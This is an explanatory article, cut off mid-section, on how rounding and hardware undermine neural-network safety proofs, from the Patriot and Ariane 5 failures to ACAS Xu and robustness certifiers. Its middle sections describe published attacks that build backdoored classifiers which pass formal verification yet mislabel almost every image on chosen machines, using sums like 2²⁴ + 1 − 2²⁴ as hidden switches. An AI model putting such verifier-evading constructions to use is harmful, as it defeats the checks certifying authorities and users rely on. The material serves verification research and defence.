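# Formal specification of how AI controllers run, including rounding, undefined operations and hardware effects

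## What a safety guarantee says about a controller that runs on a computer

A controller is a program whose outputs steer something, such as an aircraft, a car's throttle, a radar or another program. Many newer controllers contain a neural network, a large arithmetic formula whose constants come from training on data. Researchers can prove safety properties of some of these networks, but the proofs usually treat the network as a function over the real numbers. A computer only approximates that function, because it stores each number in a limited number of bits, rounds most results, and has to do something when a result does not fit. A formal specification of how a controller runs describes this behavior exactly, so that a theorem about the controller also holds for the program running on the computer.

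### Two failures from the 1990s

The problem is older than neural control. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The US General Accounting Office's 1992 report to Congress, *Patriot Missile Defense*, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software converted that count to a real number of seconds, using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the converted time was slightly short. The shortfall was less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick, but it grew with every hour of running. After eight hours it was 0.0275 seconds. After a hundred hours, roughly how long the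 battery had been on, it was 0.3433 seconds, and the area where the radar looked for the missile had shifted by 687 metres.

A failed number conversion led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds into the flight, a computer in the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and motion tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold, so the conversion raised an error. The code did not handle the error, and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran identical software, had shut down moments earlier for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

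According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers had identified seven variables that could trigger this kind of error and protected four of them. To save processor time, they left the other three unprotected because they judged those values to be physically limited or well within range. That judgement was correct for Ariane 4, the rocket the software came from. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the unit's specification did not include its trajectory. The European Space Agency's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), attributes the loss to errors of specification and design rather than to a broken part.

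Both formulas are correct over the real numbers. Dividing the count by ten gives the time in seconds, and converting a number from one type to another leaves it unchanged. The faults appear only once the description includes register widths, rounding, and what the processor does with a value that does not fit. The first program was also safe in missile batteries that run for a few hours at a time, and the second in rockets that gain horizontal speed slowly, but nobody had stated these limits as conditions of use. The Inquiry Board held that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of such limits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, cite both accidents when they argue that guarantees about neural networks should extend to the code.

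### What a verified property looks like

The standard example of a verified neural controller is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had used a lookup table to turn sensor readings into manoeuvres, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verification algorithm of the same name, describes the design. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left,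 weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. It applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, and both aircraft are moving at more than about 960 feet per second. For every such input, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

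Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing cannot show that a property holds everywhere in a region, because there are untried inputs between any two test points. The Reluplex algorithm turns the network and the negation of the property into one system of equations and constraints, then searches for a solution, which would be an input that violates the property. If no solution exists, the property holds everywhere in the region. Property 3 held on all 42 networks to which it applied, after a little under eight hours of computing in total. The networks are still used to test verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu problems in that year's contest.

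### One neuron, step by step

What exactly has such a proof established? That depends on what one takes the network to be, and a single neuron is enough to see why. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (this sum is a dot product), adds a constant called the bias, and in many networks replaces a negative result with zero. With three inputs the formula is

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b).

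On paper this is one value. A program gets there in steps. Write fl(…) for "compute exactly, then round to a number the machine can hold". One program for the neuron is then:

```
p₁ = fl(w₁ · x₁)
p₂ = fl(w₂ · x₂)
p₃ = fl(w₃ · x₃)
s₁ = fl(p₁ + p₂)
s₂ = fl(s₁ + p₃)
s₃ = fl(s₂ + b)
y  = max(0, s₃)
```

This list is a small operational semantics, a precise definition of what a program does, step by step, on a given machine. A full semantics describes the machine's state at each moment and gives a rule for every possible step, including problem cases such as a conversion whose result does not fit. Here each input leads to exactly one run.

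Fast software often does not guarantee this order. A processor with many arithmetic units may add p₂ and p₃ while another unit adds p₁ and b. The semantics therefore needs a looser rule: while more than one term remains, replace any two of them with their rounded sum. Under this rule, one input has a set of possible runs, since the additions can be grouped in 15 ways for four terms and 34,459,425 ways for ten. Many chips also have a fused operation that multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end, which adds more possible runs. If the platform permits all of these runs, a definition that lists only one of them does not describe it correctly.

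### Number formats

How much the runs can differ depends on the number format. Floating point is binary scientific notation, with a sign, a fraction with a fixed number of digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. More fraction bits give finer precision, and more exponent bits give a wider range. Manino and colleagues note that the main machine-learning libraries use the 32-bit format by default, while specialised chips tend to use shorter ones.

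| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Unit roundoff | Largest finite value | Smallest normal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 11 | 52 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |

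Computers usually round to nearest, which means they return the closest number the format can hold or, in a tie, the one whose last bit is zero. The unit roundoff is the largest relative error that one such operation can introduce, provided the result stays in the normal range. In float16, for example, consecutive numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. The sum 2,048 + 1 is therefore halfway between 2,048 and 2,050 and rounds to 2,048, so a float16 counter that goes up by one each time stops increasing when it reaches 2,048.

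The two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, fail in different ways. In float16, 300 × 300 is too large to represent, so it overflows and the result is the special value infinity. In bfloat16 the product fits, but the format keeps only two or three decimal digits of it. Some operations, such as 0/0 and infinity minus infinity, have no sensible result. For these the machine returns NaN ("not a number"), which then passes into most later calculations that use it.

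Subnormal numbers lie between zero and the values in the last column of the table. They have fewer significant bits the closer they are to zero, so the unit roundoff no longer bounds the relative error. Some machines replace them with zero, so the same program can compute a tiny positive number on one chip and zero on another.

Fixed-point numbers avoid some rounding errors. A fixed-point number is an integer read with an implied binary point. With 16 bits, eight of them after the point, it covers the range from −128 to just under 128 in steps of 1/256. Adding two such numbers involves no rounding, so the order of a sum does not matter unless something overflows. The range is small, though, and platforms handle overflow differently. Some wrap around from the largest value to the most negative one, some stay at the largest value, and some, like the computer on Ariane 5, raise an error.

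### Why the order of a sum matters

In float64, the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 depends on where the brackets go:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The two answers are neighbours, with no float64 number between them. Still, they are different numbers, and addition has stopped being associative.

With inputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all weights equal to 1 and a bias of −0.6, the neuron's output in decimal arithmetic is zero. But float64 stores none of these four decimals exactly, and the exact sum of the stored values is 2⁻⁵⁵, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The fifteen possible orders of addition give four different outputs: 0, 2⁻⁵⁵, 2⁻⁵⁴ and 2⁻⁵³. Only 2⁻⁵⁵ is correct for the stored values. The largest output is four times the correct value because the subtraction cancels all the digits on which the different orders agree.

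### The general form of a guarantee

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual verification problem as a single condition: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. P describes the allowed inputs, Q the safe outputs, and f is the network as a function over the reals. For a program on a machine, the condition needs one more "every":

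for every input x with P(x), and every run of the program on x that the platform permits, the outcome of the run satisfies Q.

A usable definition must count "stopped with an error" as an outcome, and Q must exclude it. If a semantics for the Ariane software gave no rule for an out-of-range conversion, the fatal input would have no completed run, and any statement about every completed run would be vacuously true for that input.

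Everything now turns on the word "run". Take the neuron above and call it safe if its output stays below 10⁻¹⁶.

| What counts as a run | Possible outputs | Always below 10⁻¹⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic on the stored numbers | 2⁻⁵⁵ | Yes |
| Rounded: 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), then the bias | 0 | Yes |
| Rounded: (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, then the bias | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | No |
| Rounded, in any order | 0, 2⁻⁵⁵, 2⁻⁵⁴, 2⁻⁵³ | No |

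The same logic applies at any scale, although this threshold is contrived and a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ will never matter to an aircraft. A proof in exact arithmetic does not, by itself, establish anything about the rounded program. It must be combined with a deviation bound, which is a proved upper limit on how far the rounded values can be from the exact ones. If the exact output clears the threshold by more than that limit, the guarantee also holds for the rounded program. A proof for one fixed order of operations holds for that order, but may no longer apply after a library update. A proof for every permitted order still applies after the update, but it is harder to get, and it can be ruled out by an order that no real machine ever uses.

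Specification languages have only recently let users state whether a query concerns real or floating-point arithmetic. VNN-LIB, the query format for most neural network verifiers, had no way to specify a number type in its first version. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds one. A query can declare its variables as float32, in which case it concerns 32-bit arithmetic, or as real, which explicitly allows the tool to ignore rounding and return an answer that may be wrong for the running program. Roy and colleagues thought it would be equally undesirable to exclude real-valued tools from the standard, since many existing tools work this way. The declaration makes the assumption visible, but it does not determine the order in which a sum is computed, because the meaning of a float32 query comes from the network's file format, ONNX, which has no formal semantics.

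The tool competition has met the same difficulty in practice. When one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, someone has to decide which is right. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every submitted counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program for executing ONNX networks. An input that violates the property in this run without any tolerance refutes a rival tool's proof, while one that does so only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output still earns points but does not refute the proof. They acknowledge that fixing the software makes verdicts reproducible but cannot make them independent of the implementation near the boundary. The check also covers only counterexamples, because a claimed proof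 cannot be tested by running it.

### The verifier is a program too

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can settle every question it accepts. A tool that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, so the two properties should be considered together. *Reluplex* contains a proof that its algorithm is both sound and complete, using a slightly stronger definition of soundness that also requires every reported violation to be genuine.

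That proof is about the algorithm on paper. The program behind the ACAS Xu results used float64, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error passed 10⁻⁶. Most runs needed two rebuilds or fewer. These checks are sensible, but *Reluplex* says explicitly that they do not guarantee soundness. A rounding error in the verifier could hide a violation even if the aircraft's own arithmetic were exact. The developers of PyRAT, a newer tool that came third in the 2026 competition, describe it as sound for floating point when it runs on an ordinary processor.

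### The implementation gap

Let f be a network as its developers implemented it, and f\* the version in ONNX that verifiers read. A verifier establishes a property of f\*. No translation leads back from f\* to f, yet most published work, Cordeiro and colleagues observe, implicitly assumes that the guarantee extends to f. They call this the implementation gap. The name fits any difference between the model in a proof and the program that runs. (They reserve another name, the embedding gap, for the step from physical quantities such as feet and radians to the numbers a network takes in.)

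Part of the gap comes from translation errors, since conversion to ONNX is still largely manual and nobody verifies it. Part comes from replacing real numbers with rounded ones. Much of the rest comes from decisions that the ONNX file does not record. Parallel hardware changes the order of sums. The software that executes the network may choose among several algorithms for the same layer, depending on the workload, or merge neighbouring layers to save time. Mathematical libraries differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

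A choice of this kind can arise even in a formula that looks harmless. The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the probabilities. In float32, if the largest score is 100, its exponential overflows to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. Subtracting 100 from every score first prevents the overflow. Only the low-level source code shows which version a given network uses.

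A proof that assumes real-number arithmetic may not hold for the running program, and a counterexample found under that assumption may not occur when the program runs, as has happened on some of the competition's problems. Converting a network to integer arithmetic removes the dependence on summation order and some of the rounding problems. However, it produces a different network, which most mainstream verifiers cannot represent directly because they are built around real numbers.

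For Property 3, the specified behaviour is that of 42 real-valued functions, and the platform assumption is exact arithmetic, which no aircraft computer provides. *Reluplex* reports that no input violates the property, subject to rounding error in its own solver. The trust boundary separates the components a proof covers from those it assumes to be correct. Everything except these functions lies outside it, including the solver, the conversion of the networks into flight software, the compiler and the on-board processor.

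## Image classifiers that pass verification and misbehave on other machines

Researchers usually verify that an image classifier is robust, meaning that it gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given image. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built classifiers that pass this verification but mislabel almost every image on some machines. The weights are identical on every machine, and the failures come from a change in the number format or in the order in which the machine adds numbers.

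Other researchers had already obtained false robustness proofs by exploiting rounding, but they relied on different weaknesses.

### Images at the edge of robustness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, adjusted the images and kept the networks unchanged. They trained small networks on the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), then checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify searches within a permitted distance of the original image for the image that gives the correct label the smallest lead over the highest-scoring other label. If that lead is positive, the network is robust around the original image. A commercial optimisation program does the search in float64.

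Jia and Rinard dimmed each test image until MIPVerify only just reported robustness, so that a further change in brightness of less than 10⁻⁷ would have reversed the result. Around such an image the smallest lead is close to zero, and rounding in the deployed software can make it negative. They tested 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the networks' convolution layers, which scan an image with small filters. All five come from the machine-learning library PyTorch, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors (GPUs). In 82 of the 320 cases, Jia and Rinard found an image within the permitted distance that the software mislabelled. They found one in 32 of 64 cases for a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors, but in only 8 of 64 for plain matrix multiplication on the same GPU.

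These false proofs are possible only when the lead is about as small as the rounding error. The search succeeded whenever the deployed software's lead at the verifier's worst-case image was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the largest lead at which it succeeded was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

### A solver that loses a 1

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, altered the network instead, and exploited rounding inside MIPVerify's solver. Their network contains the sum ω + 1 − ω, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. Float64 rounds ω + 1 to ω, so the sum is 0 if the machine adds the 1 before it subtracts ω. The deployed network used an order that gives the correct answer, 1, but all three solvers they tried produced results consistent with 0.

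Zombori and colleagues used this sum as the switch for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. In an MNIST classifier, slightly brightening one corner pixel was enough to change the predicted label of any image. All of the test images were misclassified or could be made so by small changes, but MIPVerify reported only 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

Zombori and colleagues defended against this attack by adding random noise of at most one part in a billion to every weight. The noise left the accuracy unchanged but disrupted the exact cancellation of ω. The backdoor stopped working in about half of the noisy copies. In a copy where it still worked, MIPVerify now detected it on 98.3% of the test images.

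In this example, the deployed network agrees with the real-arithmetic model, and the solver is wrong about both. A verifier that tracks its own rounding errors does not lose the 1. Szász and colleagues attacked verifiers of this kind, which compute correct bounds for the real-arithmetic model. In their attack, the network's output on the machine that runs it differs from the model's.

### A deployed network as a set of outputs

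Zombori and colleagues concluded that when hardware can group additions in many ways, a verifier's result must hold for every possible grouping. Two of them, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, later worked with Szász to turn this requirement into a definition.

Write f(x; θ) for the real-arithmetic model with weights θ. Its output for an image x is one list of scores, and the highest score determines the label. The deployed network is r(x; θ, E), where E is the deployment environment. Its value is a set, containing every list of scores that the environment could produce for x. The usual verification problem asks whether

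for every image x′ within the permitted distance of x, f(x′; θ) gives the correct label.

For the deployed network, the question becomes whether

for every such x′ and every y in r(x′; θ, E), y gives the correct label.

This is the earlier condition about every permitted run, except that r keeps only the final outputs, not the steps that led to them. If the environment always performs the same operations in the same order, the set has one member, but that member may still differ from f(x; θ) and may vary between machines. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), two GPUs group the terms of the same sum differently and return slightly different totals.

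On one machine, the set can have several members if the order varies between runs, as it can on a GPU. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) found that changing the order alone can cause a misclassification. Other workloads running on the GPU at the same time affected the order, so a complete description of E may have to include them.

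A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the real-arithmetic output f(x; θ), even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output in r(x; θ, E). Szász and colleagues argue that the best current verifiers are at most theoretically sound, and that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

### When interval bounds hold

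Many theoretically sound verifiers use interval arithmetic. They replace each number with a lower and an upper bound and carry both through the network. After each operation they round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result stays between the two.

In slides about the paper, Szász (2025) shows how these bounds depend on the order of addition. His example is 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, which is exactly 2⁵³ + 2. Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring float64 numbers are two apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 is halfway between two of them and rounds to 2⁵³.

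| Order of addition | float64 result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

In the first row, the interval after one addition is [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Adding the second 1 gives exact ends of 2⁵³ + 1 and 2⁵³ + 3, which round outward to 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 4. In the second row nothing needs rounding, so the interval is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. Both intervals contain the exact value, so both calculations are theoretically sound. But if the verifier uses the order in the second row and the machine uses the order in the first, the machine returns 2⁵³, which is outside the verifier's interval.

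Proposition 6.1 in the paper states that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the machine's own order of operations. For example, suppose the machine and the verifier use the same number format, and the machine adds two numbers that lie within the verifier's intervals. Their exact sum lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. The machine rounds this sum to the nearest representable number, while the verifier rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up, so the machine's result stays within the verifier's bounds. The same argument applies to each later operation in the network.

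Proposition 6.2 covers the case where the order is unknown or varies. Interval bounds can then fail, and the table contains a counterexample. More careful rounding alone would not fix this, because the verifier in the second row made no rounding error.

### Two sums that reveal the machine

Szász and colleagues built their attacks on sums of this kind. One sum distinguishes number formats:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right.

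In float32, neighbouring numbers just above 2²⁴ are two apart, so adding the 1 has no effect and the sum is 0, whereas in float64 it is 1. A verifier that computes float64 intervals gets [1, 1], which is correct for the real-arithmetic model and for a float64 program but excludes the float32 answer. Float32 intervals, computed with the operations in the same order, would give [0, 2], which contains both answers.

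So extra precision in the verifier is no protection, and in this example it causes the verifier to miss the misbehavior. Zombori and colleagues had already noted that if a verifier used higher precision than the network, an attacker could design the network around a rounding error that the verifier never makes.

The other sum distinguishes orders of addition. It consists of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, all in float32. If the machine adds the ones first, the result is 512, because float32 can represent 2²⁴ + 512 exactly, so adding and then subtracting 2²⁴ loses nothing. If the machine starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones one at a time, each is lost to rounding, and the final result is 0. Other orders give results in between. For example, a machine that adds 256 of the ones together, then adds 2²⁴, then adds the remaining ones one at a time returns 256.

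In float32, adding the ones first gives the interval [512, 512], while starting with 2²⁴ gives [0, 1024]. A verifier that adds the ones first gets the exact answer for the model, but that answer is wrong for a machine that starts with 2²⁴.

A verifier can use an error bound that holds for every order of addition instead of trying each order. The 514 terms of this sum can be grouped in more than 10¹³⁰⁰ ways, although many of these give the same result because the terms equal to 1 are interchangeable. A network also contains many such sums.

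### Eight environments and ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that it labels digits normally or wrongly depending on the result of a sum that varies with the order of addition. They ran the altered networks in eight environments, using two machine-learning libraries (PyTorch and Flux), CPUs and GPUs, and batches of one and ten images. Batch size can change which algorithm the library uses, and therefore the order of addition.

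Accuracy on the test images was 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the environment. The higher figure is the accuracy Zombori and colleagues had measured for an unaltered MNIST classifier. Random guessing among ten digits would achieve about 10%, so the lower figure shows that the network's errors are systematic: its output is almost always wrong. Jia and Rinard had to find images on which two labels were nearly tied, but here rounding flips a switch in the network, and the attacker can make the error in the final scores as large as they like.

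Szász and colleagues then ran verifiers in ten configurations on these networks. All ten missed both the attack based on number precision and the hardest of the attacks based on order. In both cases, they reported that a network was robust even though changing only the environment can make it mislabel images.

None of the eight environments in the experiment triggered the hardest order attack, so that network behaved normally on every machine tested. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure of the verifiers because an environment that adds in the required order is possible, and an adversary who controls the deployment could supply one. Whether this is fair depends on what E stands for. If E is one particular version of PyTorch on one particular GPU, the set r may contain no wrong label, in which case the reported robustness is true there, though the verifier has not established it.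 If E allows addition in any order, the set does contain wrong labels and the reported robustness is false. The precision attack avoids this difficulty because float32 and float64 are both in everyday use.

An accuracy of 0.11% is also easy to notice if someone runs a few test images on the final machine. The attack is dangerous when people test the classifier on one machine and deploy it on another, or change the library, batch size or GPU after the test.

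### Networks that nobody has altered

A verifier is sound only if its proofs are correct for every network it accepts, so a single altered network with a false proof is enough to show that it is unsound. The altered networks are little evidence of how often honestly trained networks receive false proofs, because training does not normally produce a sum in which 2²⁴ cancels exactly and leaves a 1 that decides the output.

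Some of the evidence on unaltered networks is reassuring. When Zombori and colleagues added noise to their unaltered MNIST classifier, its accuracy stayed at 98.11% with changes of up to one part in ten thousand in each weight. With changes of up to one part in a million, MIPVerify gave the same result as before for every test image. These results are relevant to rounding because rounding errors in a sum of products have the same effect as slight changes to the weights. But the noise was random, whereas an attacker would look for the worst case, and the test covered only one network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three naturally trained networks at their standard distances and also found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

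The dimmed images show that a verifier can produce false proofs even for networks that weren't built to fool it. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that overestimates how far a network's outputs can move. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its overestimate was much larger than the lead that remained. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to construct a network themselves. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes violations for unaltered test images, which is closer to practice. Rounding in the certifier's calculation made the certified distance slightly too large, and the counterexamples lay within that excess.

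Ordinary models can also give different outputs on different machines. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared medical image models running on one GPU with the same models spread over two or four. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.03, searching for versions of an image that the model labelled correctly on one GPU but incorrectly on several. The search succeeded on 21% to 43% of inputs for models that take only images, depending on the model and the system, and on 32% to 98% for models that combine images and text.

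The search deliberately pushes each image towards the boundary between two labels, where a tiny numerical difference is enough to change the label, so these rates do not estimate how often a hospital would see a changed diagnosis. Wang and colleagues explain that such a difference stays harmless as long as the leading label is well ahead. The multi-GPU systems can also merge operations and change the precision, so the order of addition is only one possible cause. No verifier had certified the images.

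Manino and colleagues write that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce. For honestly trained networks, the experiments here support a narrower claim, that a proof can fail when the correct class's smallest lead over a rival in the verified region is comparable to the rounding error. If each score can deviate by at most δ, a lead greater than 2δ is safe, because the correct score can fall by at most δ and the rival's can rise by at most δ. In an honestly trained float32 network δ is usually tiny, but a verifier that assumes real arithmetic never computes it, so it cannot distinguish such a network from one in which someone has made δ very large.

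This matters most when the network comes from an outside supplier. Zombori and colleagues had in mind a public authority that certifies AI systems. A developer who submits a network to such an authority may also control how the network runs after approval, including the order of the additions. If a company verifies its own network, a false proof would arise only by accident.

### Knowing the environment

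Proposition 6.1 gives a way to avoid the problem when the machine's order of operations is known. In practice that order is hard to find out, partly because GPU makers don't document some of the accumulation inside their chips. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking neural network computations done on someone else's hardware, mentions measurement tools such as FPRev that recover the order from the outside. It also describes systems that force every machine to produce the same result, but these are considerably slower and take considerable engineering work.

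Jia and Rinard proposed that verifiers that account for rounding should come with an explicit statement of which implementations their results apply to, because a faster convolution method or a shorter number format would either invalidate the guarantee or require a different analysis. The person who deploys the network can then at least check the number format, library and batch size against that statement. Without it, the entire environment is outside the trust boundary, and a robustness proof for the altered MNIST classifier is formally valid whether the machine labels 98.11% of the digits correctly or 0.11%.

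## A robustness certificate that holds in floating point

We can apply the rule that a lead greater than 2δ is safe only if we have proved a bound δ on how far rounding can move any score for any image in the region. Murray proves such bounds for fully connected classifiers, in which every neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. He adds them to an existing robustness test that takes milliseconds per image.

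### The test in exact arithmetic

For each rival label, the margin is the predicted label's score minus the rival's. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change: if the input moves by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L · d. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Suppose that, for every rival,

margin at x > L · ε.

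Then every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x, because the margin can fall by at most L · ε and so stays positive.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two labels is enough to show the calculation:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Label A's score is h₁ and label B's is h₂. Since (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), the first layer's weights stretch every distance by exactly √2. This is their spectral norm, written ‖W‖ for a matrix W, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, never moves two values further apart. The margin h₁ − h₂ changes by at most √2 times the change in the hidden values, so it changes by at most L = √2 · √2 = 2 times the change in the input. At the input (4, 3) the scores are 7 and 1 and the margin is 6, so the test certifies every radius below 3.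 No test could certify a larger radius, because the scores tie at (4, 0), which is exactly 3 away.

In a deeper network, L is the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms and the length of the difference between the two labels' rows in the last weight matrix. L has to be computed only once per network.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) implements this test in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a specification. The paper proves that whenever the program certifies an output, every input that produces that output is robust at the given radius. The program computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic does not round.

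Most of the difficulty is in the spectral norm, which programs have to approximate. The usual power method repeatedly applies the matrix to a trial vector and measures how much the vector stretches. It approaches the norm from below, so it can return a value of L that is too small, and then the certificate may be false. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each round replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of M's, and the program takes the matching roots at the end. For the first layer of the small network, the successive estimates are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, falling towards √2 ≈ 1.41.

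Even a program this short can go wrong, as the unverified certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021 shows. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before rescaling the vector, which distorts the result when the vector is shorter than that. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found misleading images within that radius for 8,682 of them. A second bug caused the certifier to certify any output whose scores were all equal. Rounding also produced a Lipschitz constant of zero for a network with extremely small weights.

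On an MNIST network trained for this kind of test, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. But the verified program's specification, too, describes the network as a function over the real numbers, which Tobler and colleagues identify as a gap for future work.

### False certificates from a verified program

The small network has a false certificate in float16. The exact test certifies label A within a radius of 2.9995 around (4, 3), with a margin of 0.001. The input (4, 2⁻¹⁰) lies inside that radius, about 2.9990 from (4, 3). Its exact scores are 4 + 2⁻¹⁰ for A and 4 − 2⁻¹⁰ for B, so A wins, but in float16 both scores round to 4. Standard software breaks a tie in favour of the label it lists first, so if B is listed first, the output is B.

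Real networks are vulnerable to this too, even though L usually overestimates how fast the margin changes, which leaves some slack. Murray searched for counterexamples to the verified certifier's guarantees. His search starts from a test image and finds a nearby image with a different label. It then looks along the line between them for two points that the deployed network labels differently, although the certifier guarantees the first point's label within a radius that includes the second. Finally, it moves outwards to make that radius as large as possible. The search found 30 such pairs for each of three image classifiers in each of float16, float32 and float64, and he rechecked them in exact arithmetic. The radii are tiny in float32 and larger in float16.

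The naturally trained networks had produced no false certificates at the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3. To produce some, Murray gave every neuron in the last hidden layer a bias of one million to four million and set the output biases to cancel it. The Lipschitz constants do not depend on the biases, so the test stays as lenient as before. But float32 numbers are 1/16 apart near one million and 1/4 apart near three or four million, so rounding removes fine detail from the hidden values before the output layer cancels the bias. A search starting from ordinary test images then found counterexamples to the certificates of 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images (small pictures of clothing) and 370 CIFAR-10 images at these radii. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

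The specification that Tobler and colleagues verified covers only networks without biases, although they expected that extending it to networks with biases would be straightforward. The counterexamples for the unaltered networks fall within the verified specification.

### No useful Lipschitz constant after rounding

Computing L for the rounded network would give a value far too large for a useful certificate, because rounding turns a smooth slope into steps. In float16, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, but replacing 1 with the next representable number, 1 + 2⁻¹⁰, gives 2,050. The input changes by less than a thousandth and the output by 2, a ratio of 2,048, although the exact function x + 2,048 has a slope of 1. If inputs could be arbitrarily close together, no finite constant would cover such a jump. Machine inputs are a small distance apart, so a largest ratio does exist, but it depends more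 on the spacing of the numbers than on the weights.

Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic model and separately bounds how far the deployed network can deviate from that model. The derivation of that bound starts with a single operation.

### From one operation to a dot product

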